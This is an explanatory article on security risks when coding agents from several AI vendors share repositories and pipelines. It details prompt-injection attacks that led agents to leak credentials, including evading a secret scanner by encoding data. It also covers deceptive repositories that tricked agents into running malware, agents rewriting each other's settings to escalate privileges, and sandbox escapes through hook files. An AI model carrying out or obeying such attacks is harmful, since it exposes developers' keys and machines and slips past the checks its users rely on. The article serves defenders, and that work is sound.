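# Security risks of software pipelines that combine AI agents from several providers

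## How mixed AI toolchains work and where trust changes hands

A mixed toolchain is a software pipeline in which AI agents built on models from two or more providers read or change the same code, builds or infrastructure. A company may use one vendor's agent to write a feature, a second vendor's to review it and a third's to deploy it to the company's servers. Each vendor secures and monitors its own product. The customer owns the repository (which stores the project's code and history), credentials and cloud account that the products share, so it also has to secure the points where one product's output becomes another's input.

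An agent here is a language model run in a loop by a program, called the agent client, that lets it use tools such as a file editor, a shell or a cloud interface. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot are agent clients. The client sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, for instance to run the tests, and the client runs them and sends back the output. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the same layer, which assembles the model's full input on each call. The client matters for security because it also enforces permissions. Depending on its settings, a command that the model requests may run at once, wait for a person's approval or fail.

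Many of those settings sit in the repository, next to the code. Galster and colleagues found eight kinds of configuration across five vendors' tools, from plain-language instructions to "hooks", scripts that the client runs at set moments. Claude Code reads its project settings from a folder named .claude, Codex from .codex and Gemini CLI from .gemini. But instructions are increasingly kept in one file, AGENTS.md, that several vendors' clients read. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found AGENTS.md, or Claude Code's equivalent CLAUDE.md, in 26.3% of them. Of the 2,388 repositories with both files, 1,540 used CLAUDE.md only to point to AGENTS.md. In such a project, anyone with write access, human or agent, can change the instructions for several companies' agents with a single edit.

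### From issue to production

A change usually starts as an issue, which is a written request or bug report. On a public project, anyone can file one. A coding assistant reads the issue, edits the code on a branch (a separate line of work), and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. The pull request starts the build pipeline, often called CI/CD, which automatically tests, packages and deploys code.

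A review bot reads the changed lines, posts comments and sometimes approves the change. A scanner looks for vulnerable packages, leaked passwords and insecure code. Older scanners apply fixed rules, and some newer ones also use a language model. After the merge, the pipeline packages the code into a build artefact, and a deployment agent installs it in production by running commands in the company's cloud account. The same agent may also create servers, change network rules or roll back a bad release.

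People can step in anywhere along this route, but in public projects they often leave no record of it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covered 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest. Maintainers may read code without commenting, so these figures understate human attention by an unknown amount.

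### Why organisations mix providers, and how many do

Teams usually mix AI tools for reasons of price and fit. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* found that more than 70% of the organisations in its data used three or more models, and attributed this to teams matching models to each job's cost, speed, risk and difficulty. The data cover applications that Datadog's customers built for themselves, so they are limited evidence about coding tools, but the same motive applies there, since a team can use a cheap model to label bug reports and an expensive one to write the fix. Teams also combine tools because some products do only one job. CodeRabbit, for example, reviews code but does not write it. Orosz's *Deepdive* (2026) described how ten technology companies choose editors, command-line tools and code review tools, at a time when almost every such company seemed to be changing the tools it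 used.

Some teams want code reviewed by a different model from the one that wrote it, because a reviewer built on the same model may miss the same bugs, a problem known as correlated errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists shared weaknesses among similar models as one of six ways an organisation's agents can fail together.

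Companies often end up with mixed toolchains without anyone deciding to. Reid and colleagues point out that business units automate their work independently, and their agents then have to interact. Kharazian (2026), an economist at the payments company Ramp, reported in February that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share of a year earlier. One explanation was that engineers preferred one model and sales teams another; a second was that firms were trying out both vendors and would later drop one. By May, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of the customers that used either company used both, and switching between them cost little.

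At the level of the whole organisation, using several AI coding tools is close to universal. In a Harris Poll survey of 1,528 developers and technology buyers for GitLab's *Organizations Are Generating AI Code Faster Than They Can Control It* (2026), 91% of organisations had two or more AI coding tools in active use and 54% had three or more. GitLab has a commercial interest in these results because it sells software for managing multiple AI tools. The share of organisations that mix providers could also be lower than 91%, because two tools can run on the same provider's model.

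Surveys of individual developers support the same conclusion, but less strongly. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used coding agents weekly between May and July. Claude Code was used by 39% of developers, GitHub Copilot by 21%, Codex by 16% and Cursor by 12%. With three smaller products, the shares add up to about 110%, so some developers must use more than one. However, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April survey of 1,100 people, found that 69% described a single-agent workflow, while 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used overlapping or coordinated ones.

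Repositories give firmer evidence because they show which products are used on the same code. Among 2,853 repositories with AI configuration files, Galster and colleagues found that 10.3% configured two tools and 1.8% configured three or more. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) provides the most direct measure, covering 2.83 million agent-written pull requests identified on public GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. AI products reviewed 8.8% of these pull requests, and 1.6% (45,269) were reviewed by at least one product other than the one that wrote them. Such cross-product reviews rose from 57 a quarter in early 2025 to 25,492 two quarters later.

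The most frequent pairing was Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer. Among pull requests that received an AI review, Copilot reviewed most of those it had written, while almost all of those from Claude Code and Cursor were reviewed by other products. These counts are minimums, because many agents leave no signature and outsiders can't see private repositories. Companies commonly have agents from several vendors, but having two of them work on the same change was still a minority practice in public code, though it was growing fast.

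### An example with four providers

A company with a public repository might use four agents, each from a different provider. Provider A's agent writes code, provider B's reviews it, a scanner using provider C's model checks it, and provider D's agent deploys it. They typically have the following access.

| Agent | Reads | Writes | Holds credentials for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, coding assistant | Issues, code, instruction files, web pages, test output | Code on a branch, pull requests, local files that the client permits | Pushing to the repository; provider A's service; often whatever the developer's own login reaches |
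| B, reviewer | Changed code, pull-request text, comments, instruction files | Comments, approvals, requests for changes | Reading code and posting reviews; provider B's service |
| C, scanner | Code, package lists, build logs | Findings, a pass or fail mark | Reading code and setting the mark; provider C's service |
| D, deployment agent | Merged code, build artefacts, review and scan results, server logs | Servers, databases, production settings | The cloud account, the artefact store, production secrets; provider D's service |

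The build pipeline has credentials too, commonly for publishing packages, and a job that runs inside it may be able to use them.

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands need to be checked because they pass between parties that should not be trusted equally. The example has nine such boundaries.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Why it needs a check |
|---|---|---|
| Public to agents A, B and C | Issues, comments, outside pull requests | Strangers write the text; the agents have access that strangers lack |
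| Repository to every agent client | Instruction and settings files | An edit made through one agent can change how another behaves |
| Outside suppliers to agents and builds | Packages, plugins, client updates | Their code runs with the rights of the user or job that installs it |
| Agent A to build pipeline | New code and build scripts | The pipeline may run them before anyone has approved them |
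| Agent A to B and C | Code, code comments, pull-request text | Any of these can contain instructions aimed at the next agent |
| B and C to the merge | Approvals and pass marks | A mark alone does not show what the agent examined |
| Build pipeline to agent D | Build artefacts, results, logs | The artefact may not match the code that passed review |
| Agent D to cloud account | Commands | Some, such as deleting a database, are hard to undo |
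| Each client to its provider | Prompts and code going out, requested commands coming back | Private code leaves the company, and a gateway (a service that offers many models through one address) may stand in between |

Most of these boundaries would exist even if provider A supplied all four agents. Strangers would still write issues, and cloud commands would still be dangerous. Using four providers adds three more outside services that receive private code, along with separate permission systems, settings files and logs. No vendor controls both agents when A's work passes to B or to D.

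One risk at these boundaries is prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a bug report might end with a line asking the reader to paste the project's access keys into a reply. The agent may comply because its language model receives the task and the bug report as one stream of text.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a stranger cannot open the company's firewall, but D's agent might open it if text from the stranger's issue ends up in a deployment file. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe such attacks in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems published in September. Outside content enters, and uncompromised agents relay it until it reaches one that can run code or send email.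 Every handover can look valid to the agent receiving it, so the violation shows only when someone traces the request to its origin and checks whose authority was behind it.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and commands an agent can reach. For example, A's agent might be able to open the project folder but not the developer's saved passwords. Air, a JetBrains product in public preview (JetBrains, 2026), can run Claude Agent, Codex, Gemini and JetBrains' own Junie at the same time, in isolated containers or in separate working copies of the code. Separate working copies stop agents from overwriting one another's edits, but do not by themselves limit access to networks or credentials.

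Provenance is a record of where an instruction, a piece of code or a build came from and what changed it on the way. In the example, it would link the running program to an approved version of the code, to A's agent and to the issue that started the work. Many companies lack such records. In the survey for GitLab, 43% of respondents could not reliably tell AI-generated code from human-written code in their codebase. Although 87% were confident that their team could determine within a day whether AI-generated code had contributed to an incident, 34% of organisations that had an incident in the past year had been unable to do so.

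### Telling a mixing failure from an ordinary one

A failure in a pipeline with four agents may have nothing to do with using several agents. To check, Yang and colleagues propose removing the link between the agents and seeing whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. This can mean running one agent alone on the same input, or blocking the message or file that carried the influence.

An inherited failure is one that a single agent would produce alone. For example, a hidden instruction in an issue might make A's agent publish its repository key, which would leak even if the other three agents were disconnected. An amplified failure is one that several agents make more likely or worse, whether by spreading it further, making it last longer or giving it more authority. If A's agent also copies the instruction into its pull request, B's agent might obey it and publish a second key,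 which would not have leaked without the link between them. A combination failure, which Yang and colleagues call "composition-induced", happens only when the agents are linked. For example, A's agent, which has no cloud access, might write a faulty clean-up script, and D's agent, which would never have written one, might run it and delete a database.

The test does not fit every case. Some security properties exist only between agents, such as whether B's review is independent of A's work, and removing B would remove the property itself. Yang and colleagues treat these as a separate group, "structurally multi-agent" effects, for which an experiment has to keep the agents together and vary the relation between them. Real incidents are also hard to test because nobody can rerun them under controlled conditions, and logs may show the path the harm took but not which step caused it.

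Researchers have seldom compared multi-agent systems with single agents, even when they could have. Among 44 works on evaluating multi-agent security, Yang and colleagues found 21 that tested for inherited or amplified effects, and only six of those included a single-agent comparison. The other 15 show that an attack worked on several agents, but not whether it would have worked just as well on one.

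Even a clean result from this test doesn't show whether mixing providers contributed to the failure. Yang and colleagues count separate participants, whatever models they run on, so one model playing coder, reviewer and deployer in turn qualifies as a multi-agent system if the three roles act as separate participants. A second comparison can isolate the effect of providers by keeping the link but giving B's job to another agent from provider A. If the failure stays the same, having two agents was enough to cause it. If it disappears or shrinks, the mix contributed, and if it gets worse, the mix was giving some protection. This swap normally changes the client along with the model, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb caution that different products may share a model, while one product may run several. Separating the model's effect from the client's requires running different models in the same client,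 with the same permissions and task.

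## Instructions hidden in issues, pull requests and repositories: PromptPwnd and Comment and Control

Many projects run AI agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for build pipelines. A file in the repository lists the jobs that GitHub should run after particular events, such as a stranger opening an issue. GitHub starts a temporary machine for each job and gives it a GitHub token, which lets the job read the repository and, if the project allows it, make changes. A job that runs an agent also needs a key for the model provider's service, and anyone who copies that key can use the service at the project's expense.

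Jobs usually receive these credentials as environment variables, named values that a program gets when it starts. An agent that can run commands in the job can often read them. Two disclosures, PromptPwnd in December 2025 and Comment and Control in April 2026, showed how a stranger could use prompt injection to make several vendors' agents publish the credentials.

### PromptPwnd

The security company Aikido found the weakness in pipelines on GitHub and on its competitor GitLab. Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, illustrates it with Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, where a job used Gemini to sort new issues. The attack has four steps:

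1. A stranger opens an issue. Below an ordinary bug report, the text contains a block that poses as extra project instructions for Gemini.
2. The job copies the issue's title and body into the agent's prompt.
3. Gemini follows the block as if the project had written it. The job allows Gemini four commands: printing text, and viewing, editing and commenting on issues.
4. Gemini edits the issue so that it contains the project's Gemini key and GitHub token, which anyone who opens the page can read.

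Aikido ran the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so it exposed no real Google keys. The same method could have leaked a Google Cloud access token used in that job. Google fixed its repository within four days of Aikido's report.

Google had protected the job against an older attack, in which a stranger's text runs directly as a command. That protection does not help when the text reaches a model that can run commands itself. The short list of permitted commands did not help either, because it included editing issues, and anyone can read an issue on a public project.

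Daelman names three other products with the same pattern, but they became vulnerable only if a project changed their default settings. Claude Code's action normally runs only for people who can write to the repository. In Aikido's tests, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token once a project lifted that limit, even if Claude fetched the issue itself instead of receiving it in the prompt. OpenAI's Codex action has the same limit and also gives up administrator rights by default, so a project had to change both settings to become vulnerable. GitHub's AI Inference, which is simpler than a full agent, became risky when a project connected it to GitHub's tools.

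According to Daelman, the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. The post does not name them, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Only some workflows had a confirmed route to exploitation, according to the post. Aikido also sells a scanner that looks for the pattern. The Google case is stronger evidence because Daelman published the details and Google fixed the flaw.

### Comment and Control

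Aonan Guan, a security researcher, had reported a similar flaw to Anthropic in October 2025, before PromptPwnd appeared. Guan then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University to try the attack on Google's and GitHub's agents. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes the results. The name "Comment and Control" is a play on "command and control", the servers that attackers normally use to direct malware. In this attack, GitHub replaced those servers, carrying instructions to the agents and stolen credentials back to the attacker.

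| | Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Copilot Agent (GitHub) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Checks pull requests for security flaws | Responds to issues | Writes code for issues assigned to it |
| Place of the instructions | Pull-request title | Issue title and comments | Part of an issue that the web page does not display |
| Trigger | Opening the pull request | Opening the issue or commenting | A victim assigning the issue to Copilot |
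| Defences | In the model and its prompt | In the model and its prompt | The same, plus a credential filter, a secret scanner and a firewall |
| Where credentials came out | Review comment and job log | Public issue comment | A file in a new pull request |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| CVE entry or advisory by April 2026 | None | None | None |

Copilot had the most protection, but each of its extra defences had a gap. GitHub removed credentials from the shell in which Copilot ran commands, but two other programs on the same machine kept them in environment variables that the shell could read. The secret scanner looked for the opening letters of GitHub tokens, which were no longer recognisable after Copilot encoded the data. The firewall had to let Copilot reach GitHub, and Copilot sent the credentials there in an ordinary code change.

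GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan used Copilot's own code to show that the filter was meant to prevent this leak. GitHub then called the problem "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further.

Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, but replied that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked one command that lists running programs and expanded its documentation. The documentation tells customers to use the action only on trusted pull requests, and to have a maintainer approve each run for outside contributors (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). This severely limits the action as a security reviewer, since outside contributions are the ones that most need checking.

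Not every project that used these products was open to attack, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by pull requests from forks (outsiders' own copies of a repository). Some projects override this default, but Guan does not estimate how many. The default does not cover jobs started by issues, so it would not have stopped the attack on Gemini.

Guan warned that blocking a single command would not be enough, because other commands could read the same data. Two weeks later, Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported a related gap in another Anthropic product, the general-purpose Claude Code Action. That product ran shell commands in a sandbox without credentials, but its file-reading tool worked outside the sandbox and could open a system file that listed the credentials. Anthropic closed the gap within a week.

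Google had made a similar mistake in Gemini CLI. Elad Meged of Novee Security found that a command started by the agent could read the credentials of its parent program. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned the agent's trust model. Meged presented the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, along with attacks on Claude Code and Codex. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reported that he had attacked each agent in its vendor's own repository with default settings, so the vendors could not attribute the flaws to customers' mistakes. Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*.

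A flaw in a vendor's own repository can also affect its customers. The Hacker News' *GitHub Actions* page describes a June finding by the researcher RyotaK that an attacker could use a single issue to take over public repositories running Claude Code's action. Anthropic's repository for the action used the same workflow, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the action and spread it to every project that downloads it.

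These were all demonstrations by researchers, but Microsoft also saw real injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. In a copy of a large documentation project, a fake feature request led an AI bot to open a pull request that added invisible code to a page. If someone had merged the pull request, the page would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which instructions work, so this case is evidence only of preparation.

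### Uneven disclosure

CVE is the public catalogue that gives known software flaws an identifying number. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the missing entries matter because vulnerability scanners do not flag a flaw that has no CVE number, and without an advisory a security team has nothing to track. Guan told Lyons that some users had "pinned" their projects to a vulnerable version, so they did not receive updates automatically. Pinning is a common precaution against tampered updates, but users who pin a version need to be told when to update. None of the three vendors answered Lyons's questions.

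A customer with agents from four vendors has to follow four sets of release notes, and even one vendor may announce its fixes in different ways. Anthropic responded to Guan's report by changing a line of code and its documentation, and to Microsoft's by releasing a corrected version of Claude Code. One of Meged's findings, that Claude Code could leak data through requests to a pre-approved website, has a full CVE record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), published on 23 June. GitLab's advisory database repeated the notice, with advice that people who update by hand install the latest version. Meged found several flaws in Claude Code, and eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* lists multiple Anthropic patches but only one CVE number.

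The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the fact that prompt injection comes more from a model's behaviour than from a fault in the code, and that the industry has no agreed process for disclosing it. This does not fully explain why GitHub published no advisory in the Copilot case, since a filter that misses two programs is an ordinary programming fault.

When vendors don't disclose a flaw, it is also harder to clean up after an attack. Lyons notes that an attacker can restore an innocent title, close the pull request and delete the bot's comment. A company that has not heard of the flaw has no reason to search its logs or replace its keys. Companies that compare suppliers by their number of CVE entries may also misjudge them, because a vendor that fixes flaws quietly will look safer than one that reports them.

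### Agents that inspect unfamiliar code

Companies also use agents to check whether outside code is safe. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on such agents that its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, called Friendly Fire. They added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. The copy's documentation then recommended running a script as a routine security check, and the script started a malicious program. The researchers placed the source code of a harmless program with the same name next to the malicious one, so that the malicious program appeared to come from that code.

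Milanov and Khlaaf then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. The agents read the documentation, inspected the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them. Both agents were in an optional mode ("auto-mode" in Claude Code and "auto-review" in Codex) in which a classifier approves apparently safe commands without asking the user.

The researchers designed the files to deceive Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same files worked unchanged on two other Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. A company that asked Codex for a second opinion on Claude's verdict could therefore have ended up with two compromised machines. The researchers report that the attack succeeded "numerous times" but give no success rate, so their results do not show whether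 either vendor's agent was more resistant.

AI Now concludes that changes to the models cannot fix the problem. It bases this on four models and one style of deception, which is limited evidence for such a general claim, and Claude Code had stopped a cruder attempt in which the maintainer of another library told agents to delete code. The Hacker News (2026) found no reports of attackers using Friendly Fire. AI Now informed both vendors, although the attack fell outside their disclosure policies. Neither vendor replied to questions for ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. The outside experts quoted in that article disagree about the lesson. Roey Eliyahu of Salt Security sees the problem as a structural property of these agents that vendors cannot patch, while Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI argues that companies should not give up on AI for defence.

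AI Now advises against letting an agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if its output informs security decisions. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most AI review of outside contributions, because even if a reviewer can only read and comment, its comments influence what the project merges.

A demonstration from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, kept the harmful command out of the repository. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code only to get a newly downloaded project running, not to assess its security. The project stopped with an error message that recommended a setup command. Claude Code ran the command, which started a script that fetched a line of text from the attacker's internet records and executed it, giving the attacker control of the machine with the developer's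 rights.

A careful reviewer or a simple rule could have found the script's instruction to download text and run it, because that instruction was in the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack is true only of the harmful command itself. They also tested only one vendor's agent. Their method still matters for a mixed toolchain, because the attacker can change the command after provider C's scanner has approved the project and before provider A's agent downloads and runs it.

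### A second agent is a second target

Nearly all of these attacks worked on one agent at a time. Under Yang and colleagues' test, these failures are inherited, because disconnecting the other agents would not have protected the credentials. The exception is Meged's attack on Codex. OpenAI's workflow for spotting duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same folder, and the attacker used the first run to write an instruction file that the second, more privileged run trusted. This was a combination failure, but it did not depend on mixing providers.

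Adding a second vendor's agent still increases the exposure. Suppose two agents read every new issue and a certain injection works on each of them one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that the injection works on at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If they always fail together, the chance stays at 10%, but each successful injection exposes two sets of credentials instead of one. Friendly Fire transferred from Claude to GPT-5.5, which suggests that failures do overlap between vendors, though nobody has measured by how much.

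Adding a second agent gives attackers a second target, even if both agents come from the same vendor. An agent from another provider also adds its own key, default settings and flaws. An attacker needs to compromise only the weakest agent, so a carefully configured Codex action does not protect a project whose Claude Code action accepts instructions from anyone.

Attackers have already targeted several tools at once. In 2026, someone added five files to a Microsoft repository. StepSecurity found that the files could start malicious code through four developer tools, in one case whenever a Claude Code session began. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reported that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its repositories while it investigated. This attack used settings files instead of instructions to a model, and the attacker could already write to the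 repository. But it shows that targeting another vendor's tool can take only one more small file.

A reviewer from a second vendor could also stop some attacks. Its review would have come too late in PromptPwnd and Comment and Control, where the credentials became public as soon as the first agent posted them. It might have helped with the altered documentation page, which could not cause harm until someone merged the change.

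### Keeping strangers' text away from credentials

Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an AI workflow may have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. Google's issue-sorting job had all three.

One way to follow the rule is to split reading and writing into separate jobs. In the first, an agent reads the issue with a read-only token and returns one label from a fixed list. In the second, a program that runs no model and never receives the issue's text checks that the label is on the list and applies it. A hidden instruction can then cause a wrong label, but it cannot make the agent edit the issue or publish a token through it. The jobs also must not share files, as Meged's attack on Codex showed. OpenAI responded to that attack by splitting the workflow into isolated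 jobs.

The reading job still needs its model provider's key and may leak it through the job log, one of the routes in Guan's attack on Claude. Microsoft therefore advises using a separate key for each workflow, with alerts for unusual use. Daelman suggests restricting which network addresses can use a GitHub token, so that a stolen token is less useful.

Daelman and Guan also both recommend giving agents fewer tools. Guan prefers listing permitted tools to listing forbidden ones, so that a reviewing agent has no shell unless it needs one, and an agent that summarises issues has no token that can change them. Google's four permitted commands show that a short list is not enough by itself. Maintainers also have to check what an attacker could publish or change with each command.

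Human approval gives only partial protection. Requiring a maintainer to approve jobs for outside contributors stops attacks that start automatically, but the victim in the Copilot attack could not see the hidden text before assigning the issue. AI Now adds that people who must approve every command become tired and stop checking. It also warns against relying on sandboxes, since Claude Code's sandbox had flaws in 2026 that let code escape. AI Now's researchers did not attempt an escape themselves. A sandbox without credentials would still limit what a successful injection could steal.

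None of the disclosures compared protected pipelines with unprotected ones, so the case for these measures is based on how each attack worked. Customers who combine agents from several providers also have to apply the measures to each product separately. For example, Claude Code's action and the Codex action use differently named settings to control whether strangers can start the agent, and tightening one leaves the other unchanged.

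## One vendor's agent changing another's settings in a shared workspace

When two vendors' agents work in the same project folder, each can often edit the other's settings. An attacker who hijacks one agent through prompt injection can use it to remove the other's restrictions, such as the requirement to ask before running a command. This attack requires two agents, unlike most of the attacks on GitHub Actions.

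### From one agent to two

An earlier version of the attack made an agent change its own settings. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, describes a product that stored its approval setting in the project folder, so an attacker could make the agent switch off approvals for all its later actions. Security researcher Johann Rehberger found similar flaws in Copilot, Amazon's Kiro and a few other agents. Some vendors then began to require the user's permission for such edits. GitHub (2025) announced on 12 September that Copilot would ask for confirmation before changing certain files.

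In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, published the same month, Rehberger showed that Copilot could still change the settings of other vendors' clients. The attack has three steps:

1. A prompt injection hijacks Copilot.
2. Copilot edits Claude Code's list of MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent extra tools. The new entry points to a program that the attacker chose.
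3. The next time the developer uses Claude Code, it loads the list and starts the program.

Rehberger adds an optional fourth step, in which Claude Code changes Copilot's settings in return. Willison (2025) observed in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that sensible agents could no longer change their own settings, but running several agents in one environment brought the vulnerability back.

Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub and makes VS Code, the editor used in the attack. Microsoft did not consider it severe enough to fix immediately, though its team might look into better protections. The attack works only if the developer uses both products and an injection reaches Copilot first, but if it succeeds, the attacker can run any program with the developer's rights. Responsibility was split between two companies, since Microsoft's product wrote the file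 and Anthropic's acted on it.

Six months later, Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found the same weakness between Claude Code and Codex, although both now protected their own settings better. Codex ran in a sandbox that made its settings folder read-only but left the rest of the project writable. Claude Code had no sandbox by default and relied on approval requests and the model's caution. Each agent would weaken the other's settings, even though it generally refused to weaken its own or its sandbox prevented it.

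Kaplan's first attempt failed because one file held the instructions for both agents, and agents that can read the whole plan tend to recognise it as an attack. In the second attempt, Kaplan gave each agent only the part about the other, and both complied.

The attack works because each vendor protects its own agent's settings but treats another vendor's as ordinary project files. Codex's sandbox blocks changes to Codex's settings, but it handles Claude Code's settings like any other file that Codex might need to edit. The change takes effect only when the developer next starts Claude Code, which loads its settings from the usual location. Neither client handles both steps, so neither has an obvious point at which to stop the attack.

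Kaplan does not report how often the attack succeeded. The results may also become outdated quickly, since Codex would still rewrite its own settings two minor versions earlier.

Under Yang and colleagues' test, this is a combination failure, because each agent generally refused when acting alone. Mixing providers also seems to have contributed. With two copies of Claude Code, the first would have had to change settings that it already treated as sensitive. Kaplan did not test that arrangement, and two agents that use the same client can still fail in this way if one has too much access. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) describes such a case in PentestGPT, an AI tool that tests systems for weaknesses. PentestGPT's worker agent could take over the more privileged agent that directs it by writing to the folder from which Claude Code loads its settings.

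### The older problem of start-up scripts

Kaplan compares the attack with PowerShell profiles. A profile is a script that PowerShell, a command-line program for Windows, runs whenever it starts. An attacker with ordinary rights can change a user's profile. If the user later opens PowerShell as an administrator, the attacker's addition runs with administrator rights. PowerShell is then a confused deputy, because it uses its authority for whoever edited the script. Administrators can avoid this by starting PowerShell without the profile. Linux shell start-up files and build scripts can cause the same problem.

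With coding agents, the second program doesn't need a more powerful user account. Claude Code and Codex usually run under the same developer's account, and the attacker gains looser rules, such as fewer approval requests or no sandbox. The first step is also easier than changing a PowerShell profile, which requires the attacker to find a way to write to it. A coding agent routinely writes files, so the attacker only has to redirect it.

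### Files that take effect outside the sandbox

The program that acts on the changed file doesn't have to be another agent. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) described seven ways around the protections of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, which their company, Pillar Security, published in July. In almost every case, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote something it was allowed to write, which a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe.

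One of the seven flaws arose because Cursor accepted hooks written for a rival product, Claude Code. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) describes a test in which Cursor's sandboxed agent created a Claude Code settings file containing such a hook. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor ran the hook's command outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions and without asking. The test command only opened a calculator, but a malicious command could have stolen data. Cursor rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 3.0.0.

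This attack needed only Cursor, so it was an inherited failure, but Cursor's support for a second vendor's format made it possible. Cohen says this happens because developers concentrate on protecting their product's main settings folder and regard compatibility with another product as harmless. Before the fix, a third vendor's agent could probably have affected both Claude Code and Cursor by changing one file.

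The other findings show that many ordinary project files can trigger a program. In one, Cursor's agent replaced the project's copy of the Python interpreter, and an extension outside the sandbox ran it while checking which versions were available. In another, Antigravity's agent wrote a task file that the editor later ran automatically. A few of the seven worked differently. For example, agents in three of the products could send requests to Docker, a program that runs containers and has wide access to the machine.

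Pillar lists five of the seven findings as fixed. Google judged the two in Antigravity difficult to exploit because the user must first trust a malicious repository. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Pillar replied that trusting such a repository is exactly the everyday risk these agents introduce. Pillar has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product that monitors these handovers, but the vendors' fixes support most of its findings.

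### What the vendors protect now

Anthropic, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* describe which files their agents cannot freely change.

| Client | Protection for its own settings | Protection for rivals' settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (November 2026) | Its settings folder and its list of MCP servers, in every mode except the one that skips all checks | VS Code's folder, where Copilot keeps many settings, but not the folders of Codex, Gemini CLI or Cursor |
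| Codex (May 2026) | Its settings folder is read-only in the default sandbox | None listed |
| Copilot in VS Code | A request for approval if the file matches certain patterns | Depends on the patterns, which users can change; Microsoft's example includes no rival's folder |

Claude Code protects the VS Code folder, which makes Rehberger's return step harder. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists the other's settings folder as protected, and Kaplan used that gap.

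Anthropic has reduced this risk by limiting what Claude Code accepts when it loads its settings. A settings file in the project can no longer switch on the mode that skips permission checks. If the file specifies that mode, Claude Code starts in the mode that asks before most actions, whichever agent wrote the file. A project file can still select other modes, including one that accepts file edits without asking.

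Checking settings when a client loads them takes less coordination between vendors than checking them when they are written. If a company with four clients checks settings at writing, each client has to recognise the settings of the other three, which makes 12 combinations, and a fifth client adds eight more. If it checks them at loading, each client only has to examine its own settings. Cohen recommends checking hooks at loading, with the client asking the user before it runs a command from the project folder and showing both the command and the file it came from. Better still, the client should run hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands.

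### Managed settings

Claude Code and Codex let an administrator store security settings outside the project folder, and these settings override any in the project. The administrator can use them to forbid modes that skip approvals or switch off the sandbox. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a similar control added to Copilot in June 2026. In July, GitHub began letting companies deliver Copilot's settings through the tools they already use to manage employees' computers (GitHub, 2026).

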